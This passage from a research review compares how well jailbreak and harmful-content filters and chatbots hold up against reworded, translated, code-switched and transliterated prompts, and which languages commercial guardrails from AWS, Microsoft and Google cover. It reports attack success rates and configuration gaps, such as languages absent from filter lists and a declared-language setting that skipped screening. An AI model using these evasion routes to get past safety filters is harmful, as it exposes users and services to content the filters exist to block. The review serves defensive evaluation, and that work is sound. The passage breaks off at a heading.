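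Meta's original Prompt Guard was one of the best performers, with near-perfect recall, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its recall doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The conclusion holds without it. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests before any attack method altered them, and flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, caught 99% and flagged 14%. It also caught nearly all of the altered prompts in most tests.

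The paper also concludes that attacks in natural wording stay effective longer than those that look artificial. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the prompts from a method that rewrites requests in natural prose got past OpenAI's moderation filter, which checked both prompt and answer, compared with 14% from a method that produces obviously artificial prompts. With Llama Guard as the filter, the figures were 6% and 1%.

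The paper's tables support this conclusion only in part. Averaged over the six filters, 25% of the natural-prose attacks on Llama 3.1 8B got through, compared with 37% for a method that breaks requests into parts and 33% for one that disguises them as code. The natural-prose method stood out for how well it worked on the model itself. With no filter, it drew harmful answers to 56% of the requests, compared with 9% for the method that breaks them up and 38% for the one that uses code. The advantage of natural wording may be that it can get past filters without confusing the model.

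### Paraphrases written by language models

Most of these experiments use language models to reword the requests, because people are slow and expensive. Leong looked at 50 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had supposedly paraphrased and found that in about 14% to 20% of cases it had refused and written a safety message instead. If a classifier correctly rates such a message as harmless, the experiment records a missed attack, which makes the classifier look worse than it is.

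This makes another of Leong's results hard to interpret. Leong tested how often a classifier's set of possible labels included "harmful", using a cut-off designed to include the right label 90% of the time. DeBERTa's set included "harmful" for only 39.5% of the paraphrased prompts, compared with 82.5% of real jailbreaks from public collections. Three other classifiers showed similar gaps. Refusals at the rate Leong found could explain some of the difference, but not all. The rest might be an effect of paraphrasing, or the jailbreaks might have been more blatant. Scores for the same prompts in their original wording would help to separate these two explanations.

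Other flaws in the tests make filters look better than they are. Part of the PIDS-Bench test consists of real attacks reworded by GPT-4o-mini, and the detectors did better on these than on attacks taken directly from outside collections. The word-weighting classifier had an F1 score of 0.996 on the machine-written attacks and 0.947 on the others. Shire and Kim put this down to the uniform style of the machine-written text, which the training data shared. A person trying to get past a filter might use slang, allusion or private shorthand that a language model would rarely produce when asked for a paraphrase.

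### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar kinds of text

The results conflict less than they seem to, because pattern filters and trained classifiers detect different things. A pattern filter looks for particular words, so a single ordinary synonym can defeat it. A trained classifier uses many cues. If a writer changes a few words but keeps to plain English, most of those cues remain and the score may barely change. Classifiers are less reliable when the text as a whole is unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift.

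The difference is clear in Pinneri and Louizos's guard models. Before the consistency training, ordinary paraphrases hardly ever flipped a confidently safe verdict, but the four unusual styles did so for 6% to 49% of the answers, depending on the model. DistilBERT's collapse on programming text fits the same explanation, as does its good performance in medicine and finance, where the vocabulary was also new but did little harm on its own.

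Distribution shift may also explain why Leong's classifier was affected so much less by rewording than the guard models were. It had been trained on prompts much like those in the test, and GPT-5.1's rewordings probably stayed within the range of English it had been trained on. The guard models were classifying answers to prompts about hate speech. Hate speech often depends on tone and implication, so a small change of wording can remove much of what makes a sentence look hateful, whereas a reworded request for dangerous instructions usually still has to convey what the instructions are for.

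This division is only approximate. A classifier that mainly weighs individual words can fail in much the same way as a pattern list, because new vocabulary is itself a distribution shift. Distribution shift also does not obviously explain why guard models that had confidently labelled answers unsafe then labelled ordinary paraphrases of them "safe". These changes suggest that some guard models rely on surface wording even in familiar English.

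None of these four studies ran a pattern filter and a classifier on the same attacks before and after rewording. A direct comparison would need a few hundred harmful requests, paraphrases written by both people and models, and an independent check that each paraphrase kept its meaning. It would also have to set every classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate.

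## Experiments with translated requests

Experiments with translated requests can test whether the filter misses them and whether the model then helps. Most test only the model, but their reports often call the model's refusals "guardrails" or "safety filters", so readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about filters.

### Filters on translated prompts

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested four filters: Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Aegis-Defensive, a version of Llama Guard with extra training. All four are small language models trained as classifiers, and none covers exactly English and French. Meta built Llama Guard 3 for several languages, while most earlier research on such filters covered only English.

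The team used Google Translate to put English test prompts into eight languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Chinese, German and Russian formed the high-resource group, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian the medium group, and Bengali and Swahili the low group. Aegis-Defensive had these F1 scores on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
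|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

In the high-resource group, which includes German, the score fell by 0.02 to 0.10. Unlike a pattern filter without German rules, a classifier built on a language model keeps some of its ability, because the underlying model has usually been trained on text in many languages.

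Filters vary greatly in how much of their English performance they keep in other languages. On the Aegis prompts, MD-Judge scored 0.85 in English and averaged 0.35 in the other languages, while Llama Guard 3 went from 0.69 to 0.64. A developer who compared the two only in English would have chosen MD-Judge, which did far worse on the translated prompts.

One further test set makes it possible to work out recall from the F1 scores. MultiJail is a collection of harmful prompts in ten languages from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Since its creators meant every prompt to be harmful, a filter cannot raise a false alarm on it, and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 score of 0.77, for example, means a recall of 0.77 / 1.23, or about 62%. Applied to the scores that Yang and colleagues report, the formula gives these approximate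 recalls:

| Filter | English | Other languages | Several languages mixed in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 90% | 72% | 76% |
| MD-Judge | 86% | 23% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The last column covers code-switching, the mixing of languages in one text. Yang and colleagues conclude that it caused a significant drop, which is true compared with English. But compared with prompts in a single non-English language, mixing made little difference to the two Llama Guards, and the other two filters caught more of the mixed prompts.

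Aegis-Defensive has the highest recall in every column, partly because it flags so many prompts. Its false positive rate was high in the low-resource languages. On XSafety, another collection of only harmful prompts, it even scored higher in other languages (0.73) than in English (0.68), and Yang and colleagues suggest that excessive flagging explains this too. Developers therefore also need to test filters on harmless prompts in each language.

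The researchers also combined the MultiJail requests with general jailbreak instructions. When the instructions were in English and only the request was in another language, Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge caught nearly everything. When the instructions were generated in the other languages, MD-Judge's F1 score was only 0.13, a recall of about 7%. These instructions came from a different attack method, so language may not explain the whole drop. Still, high recall on attacks partly in English is weak evidence that a filter will catch attacks with no English.

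These results are for filters from 2024 and prompts that were machine-translated, except in MultiJail. They show that a filter's score in English is a poor guide to its score in other languages, but they don't show how well a current filter would perform.

### The models that MultiJail first tested

Deng and colleagues began with a small trial in 2023, translating 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages with Google Translate and giving them to ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo). On average, about 11% of answers were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones.

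For MultiJail they added 300 prompts from a collection that Anthropic had published, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. The team put each prompt to ChatGPT and GPT-4, translated the answers into English, and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. "Invalid" meant irrelevant or incoherent. The shares of unsafe answers were:

| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
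| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The English figures correspond to two and three prompts out of 315. ChatGPT did worst in Bengali, with 28% unsafe answers. An attacker who can try several languages is more likely to succeed than one who uses a single language. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages for 45% of the prompts, and GPT-4 did so for 27%.

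Language mattered less when Deng and colleagues added a popular English jailbreak instruction. ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers then rose to 72% in English and 81% in the other languages, while GPT-4's rose to 28% and 41%. They suspect that the instruction dominated the model's decision.

Yang and colleagues later ran filters on the same prompts, so it is possible to estimate roughly how many would both pass a filter and get an unsafe answer from ChatGPT. Llama Guard 3 missed about 38% of the non-English prompts, and ChatGPT answered 10.2% of them unsafely. If these failures were independent, about 3.9% of the prompts would meet both conditions. With MD-Judge, which missed about 77%, the figure would be 7.9%. The share cannot exceed 10.2% with either filter, but Karne's results are a reason to expect it to be higher than the estimates that assume independence.

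The same calculation for English gives about 0.2% with Llama Guard 3. Most of the difference between English and the other languages comes from the model, because the filter's recall was only five points lower in the other languages.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A higher rate of unsafe answers in Swahili could mean that the model is less safe in Swahili, that Swahili is hard for every model, or that translation changed particular prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these explanations on a much larger scale.

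One study tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages. Most models ran at four settings for output randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration received every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a safe refusal), with 0 for invalid answers, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe.

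Their method, item response theory, comes from the scoring of exams, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "student" is a model configuration and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols mean:

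- θⱼ is the configuration's general safety, and δⱼL adjusts it for the language.
- βᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English, where difficulty means how hard it is to respond safely.
- γL is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- τᵢL is what remains: the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

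English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. In this invented example, α is 1, a model's θ is 1.5 and a prompt's β is −0.5. In English the difference is 2, and the model responds safely 88% of the time. In Swahili, a δ of −0.3 and a γ of 0.2 reduce the difference to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the difference falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. A plain failure rate would rise from 12% to 62% without showing that most of the increase is specific to this prompt.

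The data alone cannot determine these values, because raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language, and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that keeps most other τ values small. In simulations, this way of choosing anchors worked well when the language gaps made some prompts harder and others easier. It failed when half the prompts had gaps and every gap made the prompt harder. In that case, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, more than the half expected from random choice.

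The formula predicts well. It ranked safe responses above unsafe ones with an AUC of 0.94 on a randomly withheld fifth of the data, and 0.875 on a language left out entirely.

### Models that were least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of all ten languages. These included all 16 configurations for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models followed the older pattern more closely and often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

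Several configurations share each underlying model, so 22 overstates the number of separate cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages. Grok's differences are much larger:

| Language | Unsafe answers, all Grok configurations |
|---|---|
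| English | 22.0% |
| Javanese | 15.4% |
| Swahili | 14.7% |
| Bengali | 12.3% |

The Grok models that answer without first writing out their reasoning account for most of the gap, at 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The Grok models that reason first are at 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

Grok could look safer in Bengali just because it understood less. To check, the team had GPT-4.1 mini flag answers that showed a failure to understand the language. It found them in about 2% of the responses in the three low-resource languages, and removing them changed each rate by less than one percentage point. But GPT-4.1 mini was told to count any engagement with the content as understanding, so an answer that misread the request and discussed a related topic could pass.

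The audit also helps distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filter around it. Grok's API blocked only about 0.5% of the prompts in these four languages, so nearly all the safe responses came from the model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, with 53 configurations and six languages that are not in MultiJail. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs beyond MultiJail and Grok, though whether a given model shows it depends on the prompts and languages in the test. Nobody has yet found the mechanism, but the researchers suggest that companies may train for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

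Contrary to a common assumption, translating a request does not always make a model more willing to answer it. For some models, the greatest risk is in a language that an English and French filter already covers.

### Mistranslated prompts

MultiJail used native speakers as translators to prevent errors. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%.

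Some translation errors removed the harm from a request. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car became one about warming up a car, and models responded "safely" only 43% of the time. Helping someone warm up a car is harmless, so many of the failures recorded for this prompt were probably not failures.

Across the whole data set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Translation errors matter more at the extremes, so they can distort conclusions drawn from the worst cases. The paper reports that the largest language gaps cluster in physical harms, especially theft. Theft has 18 entries among the 100 highest τ values, with an average of 4.0. But at least eight of those entries come from the car prompt. Without them, the average for theft would be about 2, close to the lowest of any category.

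Accurate translations can also change how a prompt comes across. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values. Several mentioned American institutions or identity numbers that have no close equivalent elsewhere. Some prompts were not clearly harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as mostly open to an innocent reading, including a question about protecting one's own credit card from criminals.

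### The joint test by government institutes

By February 2025, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom had run a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and tested the models in ten languages, including English and French. They used no separate filter, so the results apply only to the models.

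People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but the report does not identify which is which. No language scored more than about 10 to 15 points below English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, especially outside English.

Results in French differed from those in English by only about 1% on average, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on the prompt injection set, which supplied the jailbreak prompts. Results within that set varied even more by technique. In French, both models responded acceptably to over 90% of prompts with one type of disguised text, but to only 20% of attempts to manipulate the output format.

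The Japanese team found a wider gap on the same injection set. Attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The testers put the developer's instructions and the user's text into a single message, so the models had fewer cues for telling them apart than they would in most products.

The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. In one test with Japanese prompts, 62% of the outputs were in English, and one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. An output filter that covers English could screen these replies even if it could not screen the prompts, but developers could not rely on the model to switch to English.

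A language model also rated the answers, and it disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi and 8.3% in French. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, so most of the French disagreement seems to be about what counts as a refusal.

The disagreement was more serious in Japanese. On a set of 400 prompts, people found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. A study that relied on this judge alone would have reported about half of the first model's harmful answers and little more than a third of the second's.

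The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also made plainer errors, as in one French exchange where a model said that it could not reveal a secret password, but added that the password was not a certain word, which was in fact the password. The judge marked the secret as kept.

Vij and colleagues describe their findings as indicative. The experiments were mostly single runs, used few annotators per language, and covered two models that were already dated when the report appeared.

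### Mixed languages and other scripts

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared full translation with three other ways to change a prompt's language: code-switching, transliteration (writing a language in another script) and repeated machine translation. The test used 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar form, in 18 languages. It covered three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B).

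With plain translation, attacks on Llama succeeded about 8% of the time on average in the five best-resourced languages, which include English, French and German. The success rate was over 70% for the nine languages with the least text, and reached 97% to 100% in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. Repeated machine translation sometimes raised the rate further. For attacks on Aya in Korean, for example, it rose from 14% to 51%.

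Code-switching had a steadier effect and worked moderately well across all four language groups, with success rates of 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu on Llama. Transliteration gave the most extreme results, with rates of 99% for Korean and 97% for Chinese on Llama but close to zero for several languages.

These rates need a large correction because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. They removed incoherent answers, but checked only the language, characters and length. An answer that repeated the prompt in fluent Yoruba would therefore count as a successful attack.

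Some of the transliteration results also look doubtful. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change little. But Qwen's rate fell from 90% for the plain translation to almost zero for the converted text. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely than a real change in the model's behaviour.

The paper's analysis of the models' internal states does not depend on those labels in the same way. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these states to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for all but the lowest-resource group, including in languages where the model often failed to refuse. In those languages, the internal states contained the information needed to recognise harm, but it often did not lead to a refusal. This fits the mismatch hypothesis of Wei and colleagues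 and suggests that a detector with access to the internal states could catch some translated prompts that the model itself answers.

### Four African languages from the inside

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined the same gap in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, again in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote second versions adapted to local culture.

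At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted. Earlier work had found that the resulting difference, the "refusal direction", is closely tied to whether a model refuses. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English one it retained:

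retained share = 100 × (e · s) / (e · e)

Here *e* is the difference in English, *s* is the difference in the other language, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If *e* were (10, 0) and *s* were (2.7, 6), the share would be 27%. The second entry of *s* adds nothing because the English difference is zero in that direction.

For the literal translations, 11 of the 12 shares across three models and four languages were below 10%, and six of those were slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Cultural adaptation changed these shares little.

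The models also assigned only about a 1% probability to starting with a standard refusal. That estimate covers only fixed phrases, so it misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

A low share could mean that the model understood the prompt and failed to refuse, or that it hardly understood it. Oppong and colleagues found evidence of both. Mistral gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request. But native speakers reported repeated text, invented content and switches into unrelated languages, and Amharic answers often broke down into corrupted script. The study did not include French or German, so it cannot show how far these shares fall below those of a widely used language.

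### Incomprehension and other reasons the results differ

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, deal with incomprehension by giving it a label of its own. They call an answer "deflected" if it is neither a refusal nor real help, usually because the model missed the point. Their prompts cover seven African languages and include both translations and requests written for African settings. These are some of the results, with the African figures averaged over six languages:

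| Model | Harmful: English / African | Refused: English / African | Deflected: English / African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% / 38.1% | 56.3% / 17.8% | 3.8% / 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% / 9.3% | 90.7% / 83.1% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% / 9.0% | 72.1% / 78.7% | 4.8% / 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% / 11.6% | 78.7% / 78.1% | 3.4% / 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% / 32.6% | 81.0% / 43.4% | 5.0% / 24.0% |
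| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% / 7.5% | 80.7% / 79.9% | 8.4% / 12.6% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% / 17.2% | 78.1% / 62.7% | 6.1% / 20.1% |

On average, changing the language barely altered the share of harmful answers. Refusals fell by 15 percentage points, but deflections rose by nearly as much. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case. It refused far less often in the African languages but did not give harmful answers more often, because its responses so often failed to address the request.

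In the table, both newer Grok models gave fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. Grok 4 refused more often, but Grok 4.3's improvement came entirely from deflections rather than refusals. Incomprehension may therefore explain more of the reversal than the 2% audit suggested, at least for some models and languages.

A study's result can depend on how it counts answers that misunderstand the prompt. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers to 100 prompts, refuses 50 and misunderstands 40. The attack success rate is 10% if only harmful answers count, 50% if every answer except a refusal counts, as in *Minionese*, and 17% if the study drops the misunderstood prompts. Refusal rates can instead make a model look safer than it is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found that they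 did not distinguish a safe model from one too weak in the language to comply.

A model's failure to understand a prompt is also poor protection. Akinode and colleagues found that, on locally written Amharic prompts, Grok 4.3 deflected far less often than Grok 3 but gave more harmful answers (18%, up from 13%). They suggest that better comprehension can turn a useless answer into a harmful one. However, mixing English into the prompts reduced deflections without raising the average share of harmful answers in any of the six models they report. *Minionese* found a much stronger effect of code-switching.

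Newer models from the same company usually gave fewer harmful answers. When prompts were translated directly, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% in English and 8% to 22% in the African languages, while GPT-5.2 did so for 1% in English and 0% to 8% in the African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly recent small model, still went from 2% in English to 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba, so age is not the whole explanation. The largest gaps in these studies mostly come from small models in languages with little training text, so they are weak evidence about how a large current model handles German or Spanish requests.

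Even these comparisons depend on who grades the answers. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers, then compared the majority label with that of their automated judge, GPT-4.1. The two agreed on 80% of the answers in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. Across the six languages, agreement with the native speakers averaged 65% for GPT-4.1, and 68% and 70% for two newer judges. A difference of a few points between two models in Amharic or Igbo could therefore easily come from the judge's errors.

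## Which languages deployed products, safety reports and published research cover

Researchers ran most of these tests on open models or directly on chatbots. For commercial filters, the easiest information to find is a list of supported languages. These lists don't include recall, the share of jailbreak attempts a filter catches, which can be low in a listed language or high in an unlisted one.

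### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails comes close to being an English and French filter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells it to screen prompts and answers in applications built on any company's model. AWS added French and Spanish in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). It described this as adding "multilingual capabilities", which implies that the service had covered only English until then.

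In June 2025, AWS divided the service into two tiers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) put the new Standard tier at "up to 60 languages" and promised better handling of typing errors and other variations in prompts. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. These are the main differences in AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*:

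| | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French, Spanish | "Extensive" |
| Detection of harmful content and prompt attacks | "Established performance" | "More robust" |
| Harmful text inside computer code | No specific support | Enhanced support |
| Attempts to extract the developer's instructions | Not detected | Detected |
| Processing across regions | Not supported | Supported, and customers must opt in |

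AWS does not quantify "more robust", so customers cannot tell from the comparison how many more attacks the Standard tier would catch. The comparison also omits latency, the delay a filter adds to each request.

The last row lists a requirement for cross-region inference, which lets AWS process a request in a different region from the one the customer chose. A hospital or bank that has promised to keep its data in one region might have to refuse this and use the Classic tier, whose filter covers three languages, even if it could afford better detection.

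AWS also suggests that customers might stay on the Classic tier if their applications mainly handle English, French or Spanish. This is reasonable advice for ordinary use but poor advice for stopping attacks, because an attacker can choose any language the model reads, even on a shopping site whose customers all write in French.

The Standard tier covers more languages than it did at launch. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists 84 entries for harmful content and prompt attacks (AWS's term for jailbreaks and injections). Four languages appear twice, in different scripts, so the list covers about 80 languages.

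AWS labels 17 of the entries "optimized and supported", which means it tuned and tested the underlying models for those languages. They include French, German, Dutch, Hindi and Vietnamese. The other 67 entries, including Russian, Bengali and Swahili, are only "supported", which means AWS tested the models in those languages but did not tune them for those languages. AWS does not state what level of filter performance either label requires.

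Coverage also varies between parts of the same product. Customers can define "denied topics" that their application should avoid, and the Standard tier's language list for this feature has 100 entries. That list includes Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which are missing from the list for prompt attacks. Yoruba is on neither list. *Minionese* recorded its highest success rates against Llama with plain translation in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba, though those rates are probably inflated.

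Bedrock's word filters, the part of the service closest to a pattern filter, have no tiers. AWS lists only English, French and Spanish for them. A customer on the Standard tier can therefore have a classifier that covers about 80 languages but a word filter that covers only three.

### Languages missing from the list

AWS warns customers that its guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how ineffective. The researchers ran 13 filters on 1,341 texts they had collected in Singlish, a Singaporean creole based on English, and on Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations made with GPT-4o mini. About 77% of the texts were unsafe.

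The researchers consulted AWS's documentation in May 2025, a month before the Standard tier appeared, so they probably tested Bedrock when it covered only English, French and Spanish. Its F1 score was 0.665 in Singlish, 0.185 in Malay and about 0.006 in both Chinese and Tamil. If its flags were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught between 50% and 59% of the unsafe Singlish texts and about 10% of the Malay ones. In Chinese and Tamil, it caught about three of the roughly 1,030 unsafe texts.

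This drop is much steeper than the drop on translated prompts for most of the filters Yang and colleagues tested. The classifier may have done better on Malay than on Chinese and Tamil because Malay uses the Latin alphabet, and the translations may have kept some English words. Outsiders cannot see the microservices behind a commercial product, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier could not process Chinese or the service handled unsupported languages in some other way.

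Other commercial services did far better on the same Chinese texts. Microsoft's scored 0.74 and Google's 0.68. Both companies say they have tested their jailbreak detectors in Chinese, among other languages.

Chua and colleagues tested the detection of harmful content and excluded jailbreaking, so Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks may have behaved differently. About a fifth of the Singlish texts came from an automated search for mistakes made by five filters, including Bedrock. This probably lowered Bedrock's Singlish score, but it does not explain why the score fell further in Chinese, almost to zero.

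A filter can also fail in a local variety of a language it supports. Most of the filters flagged a common Singlish expression of frustration about jumping onto railway tracks as a serious sign of self-harm. AWS's current list includes "English (all locales)", but a customer in Singapore cannot tell from that label whether the filter interprets such expressions correctly.

### Microsoft and Google

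Microsoft and Google publish shorter language lists than the Standard tier's, and both include French. Microsoft trained and tested its detector for jailbreaks and injections in eight languages, according to *Prompt Shields*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list nine languages in which its equivalent filter had been tested as of June 2025.

| Filter | Languages named for jailbreak detection | Other languages |
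|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | "Ineffective" |
| Bedrock, Standard tier | About 80, with 17 entries "optimized" | "Ineffective" |
| Prompt Shields | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | May work, with varying quality |
| Model Armor | The same eight and Korean | May work, with varying quality |

The lists are hard to compare because the companies use different standards. Microsoft lists languages in which it trained and tested its models, which resembles AWS's "optimized" group. Google lists languages in which it tested its filters, which is closer to AWS's "supported" group. The 84 entries on the Standard tier's list therefore do not show that its coverage is ten times as broad as that of Prompt Shields.

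Microsoft's coverage, like Amazon's, started with English. Microsoft described the preview edition of *Prompt Shields* as "optimized for English" and advised users to write mainly in that language, but attackers have no reason to follow this advice.

A customer's settings can also narrow the coverage. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, customers have to enable multi-language detection and can also declare the language of a request. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the declared language differed from the one it detected. An application that declared every request to be French could therefore have let German requests through unchecked.

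Model Armor now accepts the declared language and no longer tries to detect it. This closes the old gap but may leave a smaller one, because the filter would evaluate a German request as French if it were declared as French. Google Cloud has not published recall figures for such mismatches. In March 2026 it reported an improvement to "the translation process" for non-English requests, which suggests that Model Armor translates at least some prompts before screening them. If so, its results in other languages depend partly on the translation.

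Google's coverage also depends on where it is allowed to process data. According to Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region*, customers who require local processing lose multi-language detection in eight regions, located in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil. In the South Korean region, they also lose the jailbreak filter.

In Canada, where French is an official language, a customer in Toronto who keeps the data rule on has a jailbreak filter without multi-language detection. A customer in Paris can keep the rule on and still have multi-language detection. Google lets customers switch the rule off for data it is processing or transmitting, so they can choose between local processing and broader screening. AWS customers face much the same choice between the Classic and Standard tiers.

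### Language lists compared with measured recall

IBM trained its Granite Guardian filter only on English data, but the filter can also work in other languages. In IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the project's leader attributes its good multilingual results to the underlying language model. The tests used GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that includes some in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The top four versions of Granite Guardian scored 85% or 86%, but these scores are averages across all the datasets, so they don't show how well the filter works in French.

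Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, offers a more direct comparison for one language. Sendín, an engineer at the AI consultancy ML6, ran four commercial filters on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. Most of the attacks were injections or attempts to get around an application's rules. The filters ran at or near their default settings. These are the results for the three whose language lists appear above:

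| Company | Is Dutch on its list? | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Standard tier only | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Microsoft | No | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| Google | Not in June 2025 | 84.6% | 15.5% |

AWS is the only one of the three companies that lists Dutch, but its filter had the lowest recall. Its language list was therefore a poor guide to recall, whichever AWS tier the test used. Sendín does not report the tier. If it was Standard, the filter missed two thirds of the attacks in a language AWS had tuned it for. If it was Classic, the filter still caught a third of the attacks in an unsupported language, so "ineffective" is too strong a word.

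Language may explain only part of these differences. The test had no English version for comparison, and filters with higher recall also tended to flag more harmless prompts. Google's filter wrongly flagged about 7,800 Dutch prompts, while AWS's wrongly flagged about 3,500.

The fourth filter, from Cisco, nearly matched Google's recall (84.3%) with a much lower false positive rate (8.9%), so differences in threshold cannot fully explain the filters' results. Sendín's profile mentions collaborations with Cisco, so an independent repeat would be useful. All four filters wrongly flagged more than 6% of harmless prompts, and Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would accept 3%. However, many of Sendín's harmless prompts may have been harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

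Sendín also timed the filters. AWS's took about two hours to process the whole set, and Cisco's took about ten minutes. These totals depend on rate limits and on how the tester set up each service, and they do not show how AWS's two tiers compare.

A word list written for English could also raise false alarms in Dutch. The Dutch word for "how" is "hoe", which is an insult in English, so the list could block a large share of ordinary Dutch questions.

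### Anthropic's tests in seven languages

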